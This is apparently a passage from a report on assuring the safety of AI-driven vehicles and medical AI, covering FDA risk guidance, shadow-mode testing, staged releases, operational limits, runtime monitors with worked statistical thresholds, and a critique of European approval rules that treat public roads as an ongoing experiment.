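In a January 2025 draft, the FDA proposed a similar approach for AI used in developing drugs. In one example, an AI model is used to decide which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. The model's risk is high because it is the only basis for the decision and a mistake could kill someone. In another, a model checks how full each vial of medicine is, and the factory also measures a sample from each batch. A badly filled vial could harm a patient, but the FDA rates the risk as medium because the second check reduces the model's influence.

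A manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can also submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA, describing the software changes it intends to make after release, how it will test each one and what effects it expects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, but it still has to obtain evidence for each one.

| | UN rules for automated driving | FDA guidance |
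|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain | The question and the model's role in answering it |
| How much proof | Enough for the safety case to show no unreasonable risk | More as the model's influence and the possible harm increase |
| Other evidence | Track and road tests | Laboratory, animal or patient data, depending on the use |
| After release | Monitoring and reporting are part of the framework | Manufacturers must report serious harm; much of the advice on monitoring AI performance is non-binding |

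Driving rules would benefit from distinguishing, as medical rules do, between using simulation to guide a test and using it to replace one. A manufacturer that uses simulation to choose 50 track tests needs less proof that the simulation is reliable than one that uses it to skip those tests. The distinction helps least with rare fatal crashes. Simulation has a strong influence there and mistakes do the most harm, but the physical data needed for the strongest proof don't exist before release.

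### Running silently

Developers can get some of the missing evidence before the system controls anything. In *silent running*, also called shadow mode, the system receives live data and calculates what it would do, but nobody acts on its output. For example, braking software can run in human-driven cars and record each time it would have braked hard.

Silent running is a good way to find unnecessary braking. If the software would brake for no reason once every 10,000 miles, 100 cars each driving 100 miles a day would record about one case a day, and no car behind would have to react because the software doesn't control the brakes. Silent running also tests the coverage assumption better than a designer's list of scenes does, because the roads, weather and sensor faults are real.

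It has the same weakness as replay. The car follows the person's actions, so engineers still need a simulator to work out whether the software would have stopped the car in time.

In a hospital, a silent trial also keeps sepsis alerts from changing their own labels, because doctors never see the alerts and so can't act on them. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show whether doctors would respond to the alerts or whether patients would benefit. The hospital has to switch the alerts on to learn that, preferably in some randomly chosen wards first.

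### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a new fault can affect. Suppose an update causes an incident every 100,000 miles, and engineers need 10 days after the first incident to find the cause and withdraw the update.

| | All 3,000 cars | 30 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven per day | 300,000 miles | 3,000 miles |
| Average wait for the first incident | 8 hours | 33 days |
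| Further incidents during the 10 days | 30 | 0.3 |

With the small release, far fewer incidents happen while the engineers are working. The first incident is just as harmful, and the fleet still drives 100,000 miles on average before it happens. Everyone else also has to wait a month for whatever the update improves.

The delay becomes impractical for rarer faults, since 30 cars would need about nine years to encounter a fault that occurs once every 10 million miles. Developers can shorten the wait by choosing where the first cars drive. If an update changes how the car predicts other road users, as the update behind Waymo's school-bus failures did, the first 30 cars should drive where there are many school buses.

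Comparing the 30 cars with similar cars still running the old software in the same districts at the same time also prevents the effects of a change in the weather from being mistaken for effects of the new software.

### Operating limits and monitors

A manufacturer can restrict where a system operates instead of proving that it works everywhere. The permitted conditions, such as road types, speeds and weather, make up the system's *operational design domain*. For example, a braking policy trained on friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.9 could be limited to roads in that range, so that its training covers all the friction levels at which its use is permitted.

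A limit on road friction offers little protection, though, if the car can't detect in time that it has reached it. Friction isn't visible, so the software has to infer it from temperature, weather reports and wheel slip, and it may detect black ice only after the car has started to skid.

Runtime monitors check for problems while the system is driving. *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one from Route 25, a Portuguese project. It checks speed, steering angle and how quickly that angle changes. When a value exceeds its threshold, the monitor can switch off automated driving and alert the driver. That response depends on someone being ready to take over, so a driverless taxi would need to stop somewhere safe by itself.

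Another common rule uses time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car closing a 20-metre gap at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. *EvoEye* (2026) notes that such monitors are efficient and easy to understand but catch only known patterns of conflict. A car that drives past a stopped school bus when no child is in the road is not about to hit anything, so this monitor would not raise an alarm. *EvoEye* instead monitors signals from several parts of the driving software at once. This may catch more kinds of failure, but it is harder for an engineer or regulator to say in advance which ones.

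### Following one assumption into use

Monitors can also check the assumptions behind a safety case. The earlier estimate of one crash per 10 million drives was based on dangerous cut-ins occurring in 1 of every 100,000 drives, with a 1% chance of a crash after each. Suppose the company has promised its regulator to keep the crash rate below 2 in 10 million drives. If the 1% is right, the promise holds as long as dangerous cut-ins occur in fewer than 2 of every 100,000 drives.

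| Step | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the permitted roads, dangerous cut-ins occur in fewer than 20 of every million drives |
| Test before release | Count them in a million recorded drives on those roads; 13 or more is a fail |
| Threshold in use | 18 or more in any block of a million driverless drives |
| Monitor | The cars log every cut-in, and people check a random sample of recordings for any that the cars missed |
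| Response | Stop expanding, avoid the roads with the most cut-ins, tell the regulator and recalculate the crash rate |

The test allows at most 12 cut-ins because a count from one sample could be low by luck. If the recordings contain 10, the 95% upper limit is about 17 per million, which is below 20. If they contain 13, it is nearly 21.

The threshold balances false alarms against missed changes. If the true frequency is still 10 per million, chance alone produces 18 or more in about 1.4% of blocks. If it has tripled to 30, the monitor has about a 99% chance of raising an alarm in the first block. At 20, where the promise begins to fail, that chance is only about 70%, so the company should also track the total over several blocks.

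A fleet making 60,000 drives a day completes a block in about 17 days. Even at triple the expected frequency, those drives would include 0.3 crashes on average. At that rate, the first crash would take about eight weeks on average to occur, and a single crash would be weak evidence that anything had changed. Monitoring the assumption therefore gives an earlier warning than monitoring crashes.

The count doesn't test the 1% chance of a crash. The company could check that by comparing the closest distances after real cut-ins with those in the simulator.

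A safety case can look complete without any such numbers. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), a template for building safety cases, supports the claim that operational monitoring is appropriate with documented techniques and a report that they passed an audit. This evidence can establish that a company has a monitoring process, but the auditor needs the threshold and the calculation behind it to judge whether the process would detect a tripling of cut-ins.

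### Is the public part of the experiment?

An approval establishes less about safety in advance when the safety case relies more on checks in use. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) criticises European vehicle approval on these grounds. It focuses on Regulation 2022/1426, the first European framework for approving automated driving systems, which the European Union adopted before the UN rules. The regulation sets criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains and specifies what in-use data manufacturers must report.

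Eriksson says these systems can't be fully verified in a laboratory because some of their behaviour emerges only when they interact with an open physical environment. He finds that the regulation responds by limiting the conditions in which a system may drive, judging the behaviour of the whole system in scenarios instead of the workings of its components, and relying more on road tests and monitoring after sale. He argues that this last change removes the boundary between testing and deployment, so that the public become subjects in an expanding experiment and the approval process never resolves the initial uncertainty about how the systems will behave.

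This is hard to dispute as a description, and the UN rules have a similar structure. Governments already expect to revise those rules, with at least two rounds of amendments anticipated in a mandate listed by GlobalAutoRegs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

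Regulators argue that no approval test could cover everything. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which applies to systems that assist a driver, argues in its introduction that combining several kinds of assessment, including audits, track and road tests, and monitoring by the manufacturer, compensates for uncertainty about situations that nobody tested directly. For deaths, the mileage needed for proof supports the regulators' argument, because a regulator who required that proof from driving before release would never approve the first fleet.

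This argument shows that some uncertainty has to remain at approval, but it doesn't justify leaving uncertainty that a track test or a month of silent running could have removed, or exposing people to the rest without safeguards. Participants in a drug trial consent, and the trial usually has independent observers who can stop it. A pedestrian can't opt out of meeting a driverless car, so limits on exposure, rules for stopping and access to the data matter more.

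Manufacturers do much of the monitoring themselves, so access to the data is a weak point. Avenoso (2026) argues in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving* that Europe has allowed more capable driver assistance without changing its safety monitoring to match. Avenoso heads the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads. The article is about cars that still have a responsible driver. If monitoring is already inadequate for those cars, the regulators' argument for approving driverless ones under uncertainty is weaker than it appears.
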